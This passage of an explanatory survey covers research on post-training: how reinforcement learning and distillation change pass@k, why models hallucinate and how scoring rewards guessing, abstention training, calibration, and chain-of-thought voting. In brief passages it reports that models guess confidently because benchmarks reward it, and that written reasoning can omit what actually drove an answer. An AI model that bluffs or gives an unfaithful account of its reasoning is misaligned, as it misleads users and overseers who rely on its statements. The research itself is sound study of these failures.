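|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL | 1 | 9 | 4 |
| WebShop | 9 | 3 | 2 |
| ACEBench | 8 | 1 | 5 |
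| Total | 18 | 13 | 11 |

Much of the variation comes from model size. The smallest base models often fail to write a valid tool call, and post-training fixes that. On BFCL, post-training raised the share of tasks that the 3-billion-parameter Ministral solved at least once from 24% to 61.5%. Larger base models have more rare successes that post-training can remove. Averaged over the largest model in each family, the base models overtook the post-trained ones at about 22 attempts, but they never did when averaged over the smallest.

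### How training entrenches failures

On more than half of the WebShop tasks, gemma-4-31B succeeded only occasionally before post-training, and post-training made it either always succeed or always fail. Oh and colleagues connect this to an earlier finding that reinforcement learning strengthens the actions a base model already prefers, whether they are right or wrong.

This is plausible because GRPO gets no training signal from a task when all sampled attempts fail, while updates from other tasks still strengthen whatever habits succeed there. Suppose a model learns to buy the first product whose title matches the request. This works for most requests but fails whenever the right colour is further down the list. In those cases, the base model would sometimes scroll down and find the right product because it clicks more erratically, while the trained model would always buy the wrong one.

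First-attempt accuracy can rise even as training makes some tasks unsolvable. In a simplified model from the same paper, training affects a fraction λ of the tasks, regardless of difficulty, and makes each of them either always solved or never solved. Accuracy improves as long as the fraction of all tasks that become unsolvable is less than λ × (1 − pass@1), where pass@1 is the base model's first-attempt accuracy. Suppose a base model succeeds on 18% of first attempts, about the figure for gemma-4-31B on WebShop. If training made half of all tasks unsolvable, made another 20% always solved and left the rest unchanged, accuracy would still rise to about 25%.

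### How far the comparison can be trusted

A base model has no fixed format for conversations or tool calls, so Oh and colleagues gave the base models a prompt that explained the format (without showing a solved task) and a parser that accepted looser output. Without this help, six of the eight base models they checked scored zero on BFCL. On WebShop, the help raised the success rate of the base version of gemma-4-31B within 32 attempts from 38.8% to 78.4%. The post-trained version reached 52.0% with its normal setup, so the base model outperformed it only with the help.

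The comparison is still fair, because the base model already had the abilities and the prompt only made them usable. With the same prompt, the post-trained gemma-4-31B scored 54.4% on WebShop, barely different from its score without it. But the comparison leaves out the ability to work without such a prompt, which is part of what post-training adds.

The researchers also turned off thinking mode, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it acts, because the budget counts attempts and thinking makes each attempt use more computation. When they turned it back on for two models on BFCL, those models improved, but the base models still caught up at large k. Most users would leave thinking on, so the first-attempt figures understate how well post-trained models do in practice.

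A model may also still be able to solve a task counted as "never solved". If it solves a task once in 100 attempts on average, it has a 28% chance of failing 128 times in a row. Even a true success rate of 2.3% is compatible with 128 failures at the usual 95% level. So gemma-4-31B can probably still solve some of the tasks it seemed to lose, but less often than before. Chance alone would not produce 165 losses against seven gains, so the success rate did fall.

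The companies behind these models do not publish their full training recipes, so nobody can attribute the losses to reinforcement learning in particular. A smaller experiment in the same paper isolates its effect. The researchers took Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had already been through general post-training, and trained it further on two puzzle games with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), an older relative of GRPO. They tested it on 64 new puzzles per game and averaged the results over five runs. In Sokoban, where the player pushes a box to a target, first-attempt success rose from 20.7% to 46.5%, while success within 128 attempts fell from 76.6% to 55.0%. In FrozenLake, where the player crosses slippery ice, first-attempt success rose from 26.3% to 63.7%, while success within 128 attempts fell from 89.1% to 74.1%. GRPO gave similar results.

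Part of this loss is avoidable. When the researchers raised the sampling temperature during PPO training for puzzles the model kept failing, and lowered it for puzzles it had mastered, the share of Sokoban puzzles solved rose to 61.1% with one attempt and 69.7% with 128. Both figures are higher than with ordinary PPO, but the starting model still solved more puzzles with 128 attempts.

### Harder problems and distillation

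In *Beyond Compression*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) present the strongest recent evidence that post-training adds correct answers. They gave each model 224 attempts at each of 100 competition mathematics problems, 40 from the AMC and 60 from the harder AIME. To check that a model could solve the problem and not just one wording of it, they spread the attempts over the original text, three paraphrases, three versions with different numbers, and translations into five languages.

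On the 40 AMC problems, post-training mostly made existing correct answers more frequent. The base version of Qwen3-4B solved 22.4% of the problems on the first attempt and all of them within 224 attempts, so training could only make it more reliable. The results on the AIME problems were different.

| Model | Base | After distillation by the researchers | Released model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 2.5% / 47% | 22.7% / 77% | 55.6% / 90% |
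| Qwen3-8B | 2.9% / 55% | 28.6% / 83% | 57.2% / 90% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 0.0% / 15% | 1.1% / 45% | 1.0% / 37% |

In each cell, the first figure is for one attempt at the original wording and the second is for all 224 attempts. The second figure nearly doubles across the Qwen3-4B row, whereas it would stay about the same or fall if post-training only made existing correct answers more frequent.

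The gains came mainly from two kinds of distillation. The researchers trained their own versions of the Qwen models on a fixed set of worked solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model. This is off-policy distillation, in which the student learns only from text that another model wrote. Qwen's developer had trained the released models in a similar way and then used on-policy distillation, in which the student writes its own solutions and training moves its token probabilities toward those of a larger teacher. Neither small Qwen model went through reinforcement learning.

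DeepSeek-Math is the only model in the study with a reinforcement learning version. That version solved 37% of the AIME problems within 224 attempts, compared with 15% for the base model. But DeepSeek had first fine-tuned it on worked solutions, and the study did not test the model between the two stages, so the whole gain could come from the fine-tuning. The reinforcement learning version also did no better than the researchers' distilled model, which solved 45%. The difference is five problems out of 60, well within the margin of error.

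Li and colleagues present their result as a limit on the sharpening account, and it does limit that account for distillation. Their evidence on reinforcement learning is compatible with what Yue's team found in 2025, and both groups found that distillation adds answers. The teacher could already give the answers that were new to the distilled model, and it may have learned to give them reliably through reinforcement learning. Sharpening a large model and then distilling it into a small one could therefore give the small model abilities it would almost never have shown on its own.

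The AIME figures have two weaknesses. First, the base models' scores were still rising at the largest number of attempts tested. Qwen3-4B went from 27% after 48 attempts to 47% after 224, so thousands more would probably have closed some of the gap. Second, with this many attempts, a model can solve some problems by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, and guessing at random 224 times would produce the right answer to about 20% of the problems. The 15% for DeepSeek-Math's base version may therefore reflect little real ability. Neither weakness explains why the distilled Qwen3-4B solved more problems in 48 attempts (62%) than its base version did in 224.

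Another measurement suggests that the new abilities are robust. The researchers measured the share of problems for which a model solved all three paraphrases, with 16 attempts at each. For Qwen3-4B, this share rose from 26% in the base model to 58% after distillation and 84% in the released model. Memorising the published wording would not produce this improvement.

Researchers have not settled whether much heavier reinforcement learning goes beyond sharpening. The models in these studies have at most 35 billion parameters. Oh and colleagues cite experiments in which prolonged training extended what a model could solve. They also repeat Lambert's caution that the sharpening view may fit light training recipes better than the compute-heavy ones at leading companies. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) contradicts Yue's team in its title.

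### Changes among wrong answers

All these studies count correct answers, and pass@k depends only on how often answers are correct. In the bleach example, suppose training left the correct answer at 0.50 but raised the false one from 0.30 to 0.49 and cut the harmful one from 0.20 to 0.01. This would make the model much safer without changing its pass@k for any k. Pass@k would also stay the same if training made the reverse change and the model became much more harmful.

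The metric also doesn't measure whether wrong answers vary or repeat. In 48 attempts at the original wording, the DeepSeek-Math model that Li and colleagues distilled gave about 29 different answers per problem, while the released reinforcement learning version gave about 10. Their first-attempt accuracy was similar, at 7.4% and 9.7% over all 100 problems, so most of the difference in variety must be among wrong answers. This matters to anyone who checks a reply by asking again, because a repeated error looks like confirmation.

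Rath and colleagues looked for such changes directly. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on 1,500 school mathematics problems, with three runs each of GRPO and rejection-sampling fine-tuning. In the second method, the model attempted each problem eight times and was then trained to imitate its own shortest correct solution. GRPO reduced the number of different answers per problem by 1.3 on average, while rejection-sampling fine-tuning increased it by about 0.6. Both models solved about 97% of the test problems within 32 attempts, so pass@32 did not reveal that the two methods had changed the number of different answers in opposite directions.

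Much of that contrast comes from accuracy. The GRPO model was right more often (63% of first attempts, against 57%), which left it fewer chances to give different wrong answers. When the researchers compared exactly four wrong answers per problem from each model, a small difference remained: 87% of the GRPO model's were distinct, against about 90% of the other's. The difference was larger among correct solutions. The GRPO model's were about 15% less varied in wording, and the gap hardly shrank when the researchers cut all solutions to the same length.

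They also found that pass@k results are easy to misread when only trained models are compared. On a set of harder problems, the GRPO model beat the other trained model on the first attempt, but the untrained starting model scored at least as well as both. GRPO had hurt performance less than the other training method, which would have looked like an improvement without the starting model's score.

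## Why do confident falsehoods remain?

A base model that predicts text well has to guess at facts it could not have learned, and post-training does little to discourage this. Most benchmarks, and many training rewards, treat "I don't know" as a wrong answer, so guessing can raise the score but never lower it. A model that abstained whenever it was unsure would avoid these errors. Developers can train models to abstain more often, but in experiments so far those models also gave fewer correct answers. Stating in the prompt how sure a model must be before answering barely changes the behavior of small models.

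### How accurate prediction leads to errors

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for the birthday of the paper's first author, Adam Tauman Kalai, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. Plausible falsehoods like these are called hallucinations, and the researchers argue that base models would produce them even if their training text contained no errors.

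The argument links writing valid text to recognising it. Divide all plausible texts into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors. Then set a test in which half the items are valid texts, as common as they are in the training text, and half are errors picked at random. To take the test with a language model, label a text "valid" if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors. If err_iiv is the share of test items this procedure labels wrongly ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"), and err is the probability that the model itself writes an error, then

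err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The last term, δ, is the difference between the total probability the model assigns to texts above the threshold and the total probability of those texts in the training data. Training a base model makes δ small. If it were large, multiplying the model's probabilities for those texts by a single factor would improve its predictions, and training would already have made that change.

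The proof covers the two ways the procedure can mislabel an item. If it accepts an error as valid, that error makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. The error therefore adds at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv. If the procedure rejects valid texts, those texts make up some share of the training distribution, and a model with a small δ gives about the same share of its probability to all texts below the threshold. Each valid text there has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so together they account for at most |V|/|E|, and the rest must go to errors.

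If a person's birthday never appears in the training text, one date is valid, 364 are errors, and a model with no information gives each date a probability of 1/365. No date passes the threshold of 1/364, so the procedure rejects every date and mislabels the valid half of the test. δ is zero, and the bound is 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or 99.7%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, which is also 99.7%.

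Adding "I don't know" replies to the training text does not solve this. If they make up a tenth of the replies to such questions, an accurate predictor gives "I don't know" a probability of about 10% and spreads the other 90% over the dates.

### Facts that appear only once

Birthdays follow no pattern, so knowing a thousand of them does not help predict another. For facts like these, Kalai and colleagues relate the error rate to the singleton rate, the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong.

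Even if a model can learn a fact from one mention, the singleton rate matters because it estimates how often a question will concern a fact that never appeared in the training data. This way of estimating goes back to Alan Turing. If 200 out of 1,000 birthday mentions concern people who come up only once, then about 20% of further mentions will concern people who have not come up before. The model has to guess those people's birthdays, and 364 out of 365 guesses are wrong.

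The full bound holds with a probability of at least 99%:

err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here sr is the singleton rate, |E| is now the number of wrong answers to each question, and N is the number of training examples. With a singleton rate of 20% and δ = 0, the bound is 18.0% for 100 million examples about birthdays and only 7.7% for one million. For ten thousand, it is below zero and therefore uninformative. The round figure of 20% is therefore safe to use only for very large collections of such facts.

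Common facts fit the theory well. Almost every country's capital appears many times in the training text, and models rarely get capitals wrong. References to books and articles fit less well. Publishers, libraries and authors mention the same works repeatedly, so few should appear only once in the training text, yet models have often invented references. The paper attributes this to neural networks storing titles less reliably than databases do.

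A second source of error is a model that represents the task poorly. Language models of the 1980s and 1990s often predicted each word from only the two words before it. Such a model cannot tell whether "She lost it and was completely out of" should end with "her mind" or "his mind", so across the "She" and "He" versions of the sentence it must be wrong at least half the time. Modern models have subtler limitations. DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 when asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, which it receives as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K instead of individual letters.

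Post-training has reduced some of the falsehoods that base models pick up from their training text, such as common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

### A model that abstains escapes the bound

The theorem applies to models that imitate their training text closely. For other models, a large δ can make the bound uninformative. Suppose a tenth of the replies in the training text are "I don't know" and a model always gives that reply. The model assigns it a probability of 1, compared with 0.1 in the training distribution, so δ is 0.9. The bound drops below zero, which is consistent with the model making no errors.

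Kalai and colleagues give a more useful example, a system that answers questions using a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the research for general readers, lists the idea that hallucinations are inevitable as a common misconception. Some people still misread the research this way. The blog Live in the Future, for example, wrote in 2026 that the research explains why confident errors were "structurally inevitable".

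The theorem implies that a model without errors must be badly calibrated, but only as measured by δ, which compares the model's probabilities with those of its training text. Calibration usually means that a model's confidence matches how often it is right. A model that abstains on obscure birthdays is badly calibrated by δ, but its confidence can still match its accuracy perfectly.

### Why a guess scores better than "I don't know"

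Post-training could teach a model to abstain, since it no longer has to imitate the training text. But a benchmark that gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else gives 0 for "I don't know". A guess with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.05 points on average, so guessing beats abstaining whenever the chance is above zero. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards has the same flaw if its checker rewards only the known answer. (Reward models add another, because they often fail to detect that a confident answer is false.)

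Most influential tests work this way. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the peer-reviewed version of the argument, examined ten benchmarks from popular leaderboards. Nine gave no credit for abstaining, and the tenth, WildBench, gave only a little. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answers almost everything and gets more than three-quarters wrong, yet its accuracy is slightly higher than that of GPT-5-mini, which abstains often and makes far fewer errors.

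The researchers then tested a simple way to reduce errors. The model answers each question twice, compares the answers, and abstains if they disagree. The next table shows how this changed the SimpleQA results of four leading models from late 2025. The share of wrong answers is the difference between two scores reported in the paper, accuracy and accuracy minus errors.

| Model | Correct, single answer | Correct, with check | Wrong, single answer | Wrong, with check |
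|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The check removed about two-thirds of the wrong answers from the first three models and a third from Claude Opus 4.5. But each model also gave fewer correct answers, so all four would place lower on a leaderboard that ranks by accuracy.

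The researchers argue that developers use such scores to choose data, algorithms and finished models, and so select for guessing. This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect because the study shows that the incentive exists without measuring how much of the hallucination in current models it causes. Measuring that would require training otherwise identical models under different scoring rules.

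### A penalty for wrong answers

The proposed remedy is to deduct points for errors and to state the deduction in the prompt. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs L points. A guess that is right with probability p then earns on average

p − (1 − p) × L

This is above zero only if p is greater than L/(1 + L). The penalty must therefore be L = t/(1 − t) for a model to answer only when its confidence exceeds a threshold t. The last column of the next table applies this to a guess with 60% confidence.

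| Threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Average score of a 60% guess |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +0.6 |
| 0.5 | 1 | +0.2 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 |

At a threshold of 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points, so a guess with a 60% chance of being right loses 0.6 points on average and abstaining is better. (The 2025 preprint lists the penalty as 2, but its own formula gives 3.) Giving 0.75 points for abstaining and nothing for a wrong answer creates the same incentive, because the guess would then earn only 0.6 points on average.

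Exam boards have long used such penalties, including in earlier versions of the American SAT. The new parts of the proposal are telling the model the rule for each question and building this into the benchmarks that developers already compete on. Any penalty is arbitrary without a stated rule, since a wrong guess at an acronym does much less harm than a wrong figure for the load limit of a lift. Stating the rule lets the same model guess in a quiz and abstain when errors would do serious harm.

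Kalai and colleagues tried this on the same four models by adding a reward for abstaining to each SimpleQA question. The consistency check improved every model's score at every penalty. At a penalty of zero, though, the check picked the better of two answers instead of abstaining, so that comparison tests a different method. The models abstained more as the penalty rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9, all four still scored below zero without the check. Each would have done better by never answering.

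### What training for abstention costs

Developers can also build the scoring rule into training. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained two small open models on multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance exams. A correct answer earned 1, a wrong one −1, and "I don't know" a fixed reward r that the researchers varied. A guess with probability p of being correct earns 2p − 1 on average, so abstaining earns more whenever p is below (1 + r)/2.

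| Reward for abstaining | Break-even confidence | Qwen-3-4B: correct / wrong / abstained | Granite-3.3-2B: correct / wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 60.6% / 39.3% / 0% | 49.1% / 50.8% / 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 60.0% / 33.3% / 6.5% | 46.4% / 46.4% / 7% |
| 0 | 50% | 55.7% / 27.0% / 16% | 15% / 6% / 78% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 48.0% / 10.3% / 41% | 0% / 0% / 100% |

Before training, Qwen answered 65.4% of the questions correctly and 27.3% wrongly when it could choose "I don't know". Training with a reward of 0.3 for "I don't know" cut wrong answers to 10.3%, but correct answers also fell to 48.0%, a loss of roughly one correct answer for each wrong one avoided. The average score under the training rule still rose from 0.40 to 0.50, and accuracy on the questions the model did answer rose from 71% to 82%.

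With the same reward, Granite stopped answering altogether, which was close to the best it could do. Its accuracy before training was about 47%, so answering everything would have earned −0.06 on average, while abstaining every time earned 0.3. Answering as selectively as it did when abstaining earned zero would have raised this only to 0.32, because a model gains little from choosing which questions to answer if it can't tell which of its answers are right.

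The test sets had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points in this table could easily be chance. But the drop in Qwen's wrong answers is too large to explain that way.

On open-ended mathematics problems, reinforcement learning alone did not teach Granite to abstain. Before reinforcement learning, the model answered "I don't know" only 0.03% of the time. With eight attempts per problem, an abstention would appear on about one problem in 400, so there was almost never one to reward. Jha and colleagues therefore first fine-tuned the model on data in which a random 30% of the answers were "I don't know". After reinforcement learning, it abstained on 39% of the problems. Wrong answers fell from 54% to 26%, and correct answers also fell, from 46% to 35%.

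That result is less impressive when compared with ordinary training. After reinforcement learning, the model that never learned to abstain got 66% of problems right and 34% wrong. The model taught to abstain gave eight fewer wrong answers per hundred problems, but also 31 fewer correct ones.

### Whether models follow a stated rule

A model that abstains more under a penalty may be comparing its confidence with the threshold, or it may only be reacting to the word "abstain". In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) distinguished these explanations by testing 12 versions of open models from three stages of post-training in four model families (Olmo 2, Olmo 3, Tülu 3 and SmolLM3). The tests used short factual questions and models with 3 to 8 billion parameters.

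With a stated confidence threshold of 0.75, the models abstained on 20% of the questions on average. When Moon added a line to the prompt telling them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain", the rate rose to 91%. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 should have increased abstention, but it lowered it by 0.8 percentage points with this line and by 5.5 points without it. Some models declined a question at one threshold and answered it at a stricter one, which is inconsistent if their confidence stays the same. In the worst case, this happened on 40% of the questions.

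Misjudging their own knowledge explains only part of the models' failure, because they also made little use of the probability that an answer was correct when they were told it. In another experiment, Moon showed the models one of their own answers, stated the probability that it was correct, and asked whether to give it or abstain. The average score was 0.037 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold for answering and 1 means following it exactly.

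Applying the threshold with software outside the model worked better. Moon asked each model whether its own answer was true, took the probability it gave to "True", and adjusted that number using questions with known answers. A program then released an answer only if the adjusted number exceeded the threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, it released 46% of the answers, and 71% of those were right. At 0.75, it released 17%, of which 82% were right, and at 0.9, it released 4%, of which 89% were right. The models' probabilities therefore contained usable information about which answers were right, even though the models did not act on the threshold themselves. The results depend on which questions are used for the adjustment. When Moon adjusted on one set of trivia and applied the result to another with many obscure subjects, the program did worse at a threshold of 0.75 than it would have by never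 answering.

Training a model on the thresholds helped only partly. Moon trained Olmo 3 to answer or abstain according to thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. The model answered 31% of questions at 0.5 but only 17% at the more lenient 0.3, which was not used in training. At 0.75, it answered 1% of questions, but more than 93% after Moon added the line "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt.

These results do not carry over directly to the largest models. The four that Kalai and colleagues tested abstained more as the threshold rose, and GPT-5's average score at a penalty of 1 rose from 0.05 to 0.18 when the prompt stated the rule. But they also answered far too often at the stricter thresholds. In Moon's study, eight further open models with up to 32 billion parameters also barely changed their behavior as the threshold changed when the prompt specified what to reply to abstain.

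### Confidence after post-training

To follow such a rule, a model needs a realistic estimate of its own chance of being right. The best-known evidence that post-training damages this estimate comes from OpenAI's 2023 results for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. Before reinforcement learning, the probability the model gave to an option closely matched how often such options were correct, but afterwards the match was much worse.

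Newer measurements show a similar change and suggest that part of it is easy to reverse. Moon tested each of the four open model families on 500 multiple-choice questions after supervised fine-tuning and again after preference training. Overconfidence, measured as the average probability of the chosen option minus the share of correct choices, rose by 9.3 percentage points, while accuracy hardly changed.

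Most of this looks like sharpening, in which training exaggerates preferences the model already had. Suppose a model gives two options probabilities of 70% and 30%, and the first option is right 70% of the time. If training squares the ratio between them, the probabilities become about 84% and 16%. The model still picks the same option, but it is now overconfident. Raising the temperature to 2 when reading the probabilities restores the original values. Moon found that a single temperature for each model removed nearly all of the added calibration error. The models were also about as good as before at giving higher probabilities to right answers than to wrong ones.

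Preference training in these models therefore inflated confidence, as measured by the probabilities of answer letters, without destroying the information behind it. Users never see those probabilities, and the confidence that the models stated was much less informative. When Moon asked them for the probability that their answer was right, most of the figures were close to 100%, and they only weakly predicted whether a model would abstain. Moon cites mixed findings from other researchers. Some found that confident errors grew over the stages of Tülu 3's post-training, and others found that later training can make confidence either more or less useful.

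### The choice between answering and abstaining inside the network

If a network contains information about what it does not know, something must stop that information from reaching the output. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause in ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They used questions with no known answer, questions about a passage that does not contain the answer, and questions that need several documents, one of which they had removed. Each set also had answerable questions for comparison.

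Their measure compares the network's scores for possible first tokens. They subtracted the highest score among tokens that begin an abstention, such as "Unsure", from the highest score among tokens that begin an ordinary answer. A positive difference means the model leans toward answering. The sign of the difference matched what the model went on to write in 97.6% of cases.

In a random pair of one answerable and one unanswerable question, the difference was higher for the answerable question about 81% of the time. Yet the difference was positive for 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% for the 9-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 to 41% for the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3. In one example, the difference was 3.25, which makes the best answering token about 26 times as probable as the best abstaining token.

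The researchers then attached an adjustable dial to each component of the network and trained the dials to separate the two kinds of question. Only about 5% of the components had a consistent effect. Those that favour answering tended to act in the earlier layers, and those that favour abstaining in the later ones, where their contribution was often too small to reverse the total. Even multiplying the abstaining components' output by 1,000 left the rate of unjustified answers largely unchanged.

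A small separate classifier that read the activity of these components made the right choice 12.2 percentage points more often than the models did, and it wrongly abstained 2.5 times less often. Like Moon's external threshold, it relied on information that the model contained but did not use.

The study covers only finished assistants, so it can't show whether the early lean toward answering comes from pretraining or from rewards that favour guessing. Unlike in the birthday case, a model can often detect from the wording of the study's questions that nobody knows the answer, or that a passage lacks it. The study therefore leaves open whether the same components respond when the answer exists but the model never learned it.

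### How often leading models hallucinate

Hallucination rates depend heavily on which questions a benchmark asks and what it counts. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) notes that the GPT-5 family hallucinates at a rate of about 1% on LongFact, which covers well-documented topics, even without web search. The paper introduces a harder test with 950 opening questions: 250 each on law, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. Half of the research questions concern papers with only 5 to 30 citations. After each reply, a second language model writes a follow-up question, and the tested model must give sources for its factual claims throughout the conversation.

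Claude Opus 4.5 with web search had the lowest rate in the study, at about 30%, compared with about 60% without web search. Anthropic has since released newer models, so these figures describe the state of the field in early 2026.

Outside programming, the rate is the share of checkable claims that fail. A language-model judge extracts each claim that comes with a source, finds the source and reads its full text. A claim fails if the source does not exist or does not support it. In one example, a model correctly cited the paper that introduced SimpleQA but said its questions covered "time-sensitive knowledge", when their answers must not change over time. Such errors remained common with web search, which helps a model find a real document but does not ensure that it reports the content correctly. For programming, the judge checks the whole reply for invented packages, functions and arguments.

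At a failure rate of 30% per claim, most long replies contain at least one failure. Ten replies about research papers contained about 120 claims, or about 12 each. If each of 12 claims failed independently, only 1.4% of replies would be free of failures. Failures probably cluster, so the true share is likely higher. Failure rates also rose in later turns, as models built on their own earlier mistakes.

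The judge's verdicts on whether a source supports a claim matched those of two human annotators in 87.9% of cases, while the annotators agreed with each other in 92.5%. A gap of a few points between two models could therefore come from the judge's errors. The failure rate also differs from the share of claims that are false, because a true claim with the wrong source counts as a failure.

AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, defines hallucination rate differently, as the share of wrong answers among all questions that the model did not answer correctly, including those on which it abstained. According to Live in the Future, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy on the test in April 2026, at 57%, but a hallucination rate of nearly nine in ten.

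Out of 100 questions, a model with these results would answer 57 correctly and about 38 wrongly, and abstain on about 5. Its hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions it did not answer correctly, which is 38/43, or 88%, but only 40% of the answers it gives are wrong. A model with 30 correct answers, 20 wrong ones and 50 abstentions has a hallucination rate of 20/70, or 29%, although 40% of its answers are also wrong.

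The hallucination rate can rise even as a model improves. If the first model learned more facts and reached 80 correct answers, 18 wrong ones and 2 abstentions, it would make fewer than half as many errors as before, but its rate would rise from 88% to 90%.

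## What does reasoning before the answer change?

When a model writes out its reasoning before answering, that reasoning becomes part of the text it continues, which changes the probabilities of its possible answers. Accuracy rises most on problems that break down into steps, and hardly at all when the model never learned the fact in question. On harmful requests, reasoning has made some models safer and others less safe. The written reasoning can also leave out some of what influenced the answer.

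### The answer as a sum

Researchers call the text that a model writes before its answer a chain of thought. The model first draws a reasoning text r, then draws an answer a that depends on both r and the prompt x. Many reasoning texts can lead to the same answer, so its total probability is a sum over all of them:

p(a | x) = Σ_r p(r | x) × p(a | x, r)

For the bleach question, suppose that 70% of the reasoning texts begin by recalling that bleach and ammonia react to form chloramine, and that 98% of these end in the correct answer. The other 30% begin with the false premise that one liquid is an acid and the other a base (both are alkaline), and only 5% of these recover and reach the correct answer. The model then answers correctly about 70% of the time (0.70 × 0.98 + 0.30 × 0.05). Training on checked answers can raise this figure by making the model more likely to begin correctly or to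 recover from a false premise.

Many recent models can answer with or without reasoning first. To get a direct answer from Qwen3, a family of open models, the software inserts an empty reasoning block after the question (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026, *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization*). The weights are the same in both modes, so any difference comes from the reasoning. *HyperThink* (2026) notes that a direct reply can still contain worked steps, so the comparison may understate the effect of reasoning.

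Reasoning helps when each step is easier than the whole question. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro who would have been prime minister when Princess Diana was ten if she had been born three years earlier. With a budget of 256 reasoning tokens, the model worked out only the new birth year, 1958, and wrongly answered Harold Macmillan. With 512 tokens, it worked out that she would have turned ten in 1968, went through the prime ministers of the period and correctly answered Harold Wilson.

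Each step is also another chance to go wrong. If every step is right 98% of the time and the model never repairs a mistake, a chain of 10 steps is free of errors 82% of the time, and a chain of 50 steps only 36%. A model that caught and fixed half of its mistakes would finish 50 steps with no uncorrected errors 61% of the time. A model can often catch mistakes in algebra by substituting the result back into the equation, but it has nothing to check a half-remembered date against.

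### When the fact is missing

If a model never learned a fact, every term in the sum is a guess, and averaging guesses does not improve them. Zhao and colleagues prove a version of this. For a given question, let A be the right answer, M the trained model, T everything the model writes while working on the question, and R its final response. Then

I(A; R) ≤ I(A; T) ≤ I(A; M)

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. However long the model reasons, its response cannot contain more information about the answer than the model itself does. If there are m equally likely answers, it follows that

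P(error) ≥ 1 − (I(A; M) + log 2) / log m

For a birthday that never appeared in the training text, I(A; M) is zero and m is 365, so the model must fail at least 88% of the time. This bound is loose, since a random guess fails 99.7% of the time.

The theorem doesn't apply if the model can look things up. Zhao and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini 200 questions that require finding obscure documents. With a search tool, more reasoning raised its accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% and cut wrong answers from 16.6% to 8.0%. Without the tool, nearly 20 times as much reasoning left accuracy unchanged and raised wrong answers by more than 10 percentage points.

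### Voting over several chains

Self-consistency samples several chains of thought for the same question and returns the most common final answer. Each chain is one draw from the sum above, so the most common answer is an estimate of the one with the highest total probability.

Suppose a question has two possible answers and each chain gives the correct one with probability 0.6. A vote among three independent chains is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

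0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648

If each chain is right with probability 0.4, the same formula gives 0.352. More votes widen the gap:

| Votes | Each chain right 60% of the time | Each chain right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 3 | 64.8% | 35.2% |
| 11 | 75.3% | 24.7% |
| 51 | 93% | 7% |

Voting therefore returns the most common answer more often than a single sample would, whether that answer is right or wrong. The correct answer does not need a majority to win. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025) points out that it can win with a 20% share if all the wrong answers differ from one another. This helps explain why voting works well on school mathematics, where mistakes lead to many different wrong answers. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), voting over 40 samples raised the score of Google's PaLM-540B on GSM8K from 56.5% to 74.4%.

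According to the same guide, accuracy keeps rising with the number of samples, but this is true only when the correct answer is the model's most likely answer. Suppose each question has two possible answers, and a model is right 90% of the time on half of the questions and 40% of the time on the other half. Its accuracy is 65% with one sample, 66.2% with a majority vote of three and 62.3% with eleven, and it approaches 50% as the number grows. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) cites experiments in which accuracy rose and then fell in this way, which the researchers who ran them attributed to the same mixture of easy and hard questions.

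The calculations also assume that chains fail independently. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) stresses that voting doesn't help if all chains fail at the same point. For independent samples, it estimates that voting over m samples reduces an error rate of e to eᵐ, but eᵐ is the chance that every sample is wrong. With three samples and an error rate of 40%, all three are wrong 6.4% of the time, but a majority is wrong 35.2% of the time.

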